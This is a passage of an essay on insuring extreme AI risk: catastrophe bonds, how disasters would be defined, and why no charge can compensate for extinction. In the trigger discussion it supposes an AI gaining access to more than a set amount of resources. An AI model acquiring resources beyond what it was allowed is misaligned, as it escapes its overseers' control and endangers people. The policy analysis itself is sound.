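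A catastrophe bond raises money for a disaster before it happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers sell these bonds, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put their money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them interest. They would get their money back when the bond expired unless a disaster happened first, in which case the fund would use some or all of it to pay for the damage.

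Reti and Weil assume investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand 10–14% interest. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, that would support a fund of $350–500 million. They think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, but even $5 billion is 0.05% of $10 trillion.

The bonds' price might be more useful than their payout. Reti and Weil would set part of each developer's interest rate using an independent index of its safety practices, so that safer developers paid less. If investors refused to buy the bonds at any plausible price, that would itself be a warning. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could judge the risk without the same expensive inspections an insurer needs. An AI disaster would probably also damage investors' other shares, and some of the price would reflect that.

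Someone also has to define what counts as a disaster. Relying on a court's judgment would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quicker, but the event would be easy to define badly. One reader objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, measurement or industry. The natural reply is that developers would pay the interest every year before any such catastrophe, and could lower it by being safer.

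I don't think this reply succeeds for the worst cases. Investors who would be dead after a catastrophe lose nothing extra by having bought the bond, so they have no reason to charge more for that risk. The interest rate could fall while the chance of extinction rose. Safer practices might reduce the risks of both extinction and smaller disasters, but the bond would reward a developer only for reducing the risk of smaller disasters.

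### When no payment could make up for it

The deepest objection to all these schemes is that they assume money can compensate for a catastrophe, when some losses are beyond any payment. A single death can't be undone either, but a court can at least provide for the family, and the rest of the world carries on. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate. Anyone asked to trust a model with enough power to cause one should therefore care whether its developer can prevent it, and the developer's wealth is almost irrelevant.

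A charge can be useful even if it compensates no one. A developer that owes $1 billion for a 1-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe will spend up to $500 million to halve the risk, because that would halve the charge. Trout's fee and Weil's near-miss damages would both reach the developer before a catastrophe, while it could still be prevented. Neither would much influence a government that ran its own AI laboratory, because officials don't lose their own money.

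For extinction, though, the right charge can be too large for any developer to pay even when the risk is small. At $10 million a life, the lives of the eight billion people alive today come to $80 quadrillion, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing them all would cost $8 trillion. A developer that could afford $10 billion would have to show that the risk was below about one in eight million. Nobody knows how to test a model to that standard, so a government that enforced the charge would in effect be banning the model until somebody worked out how.
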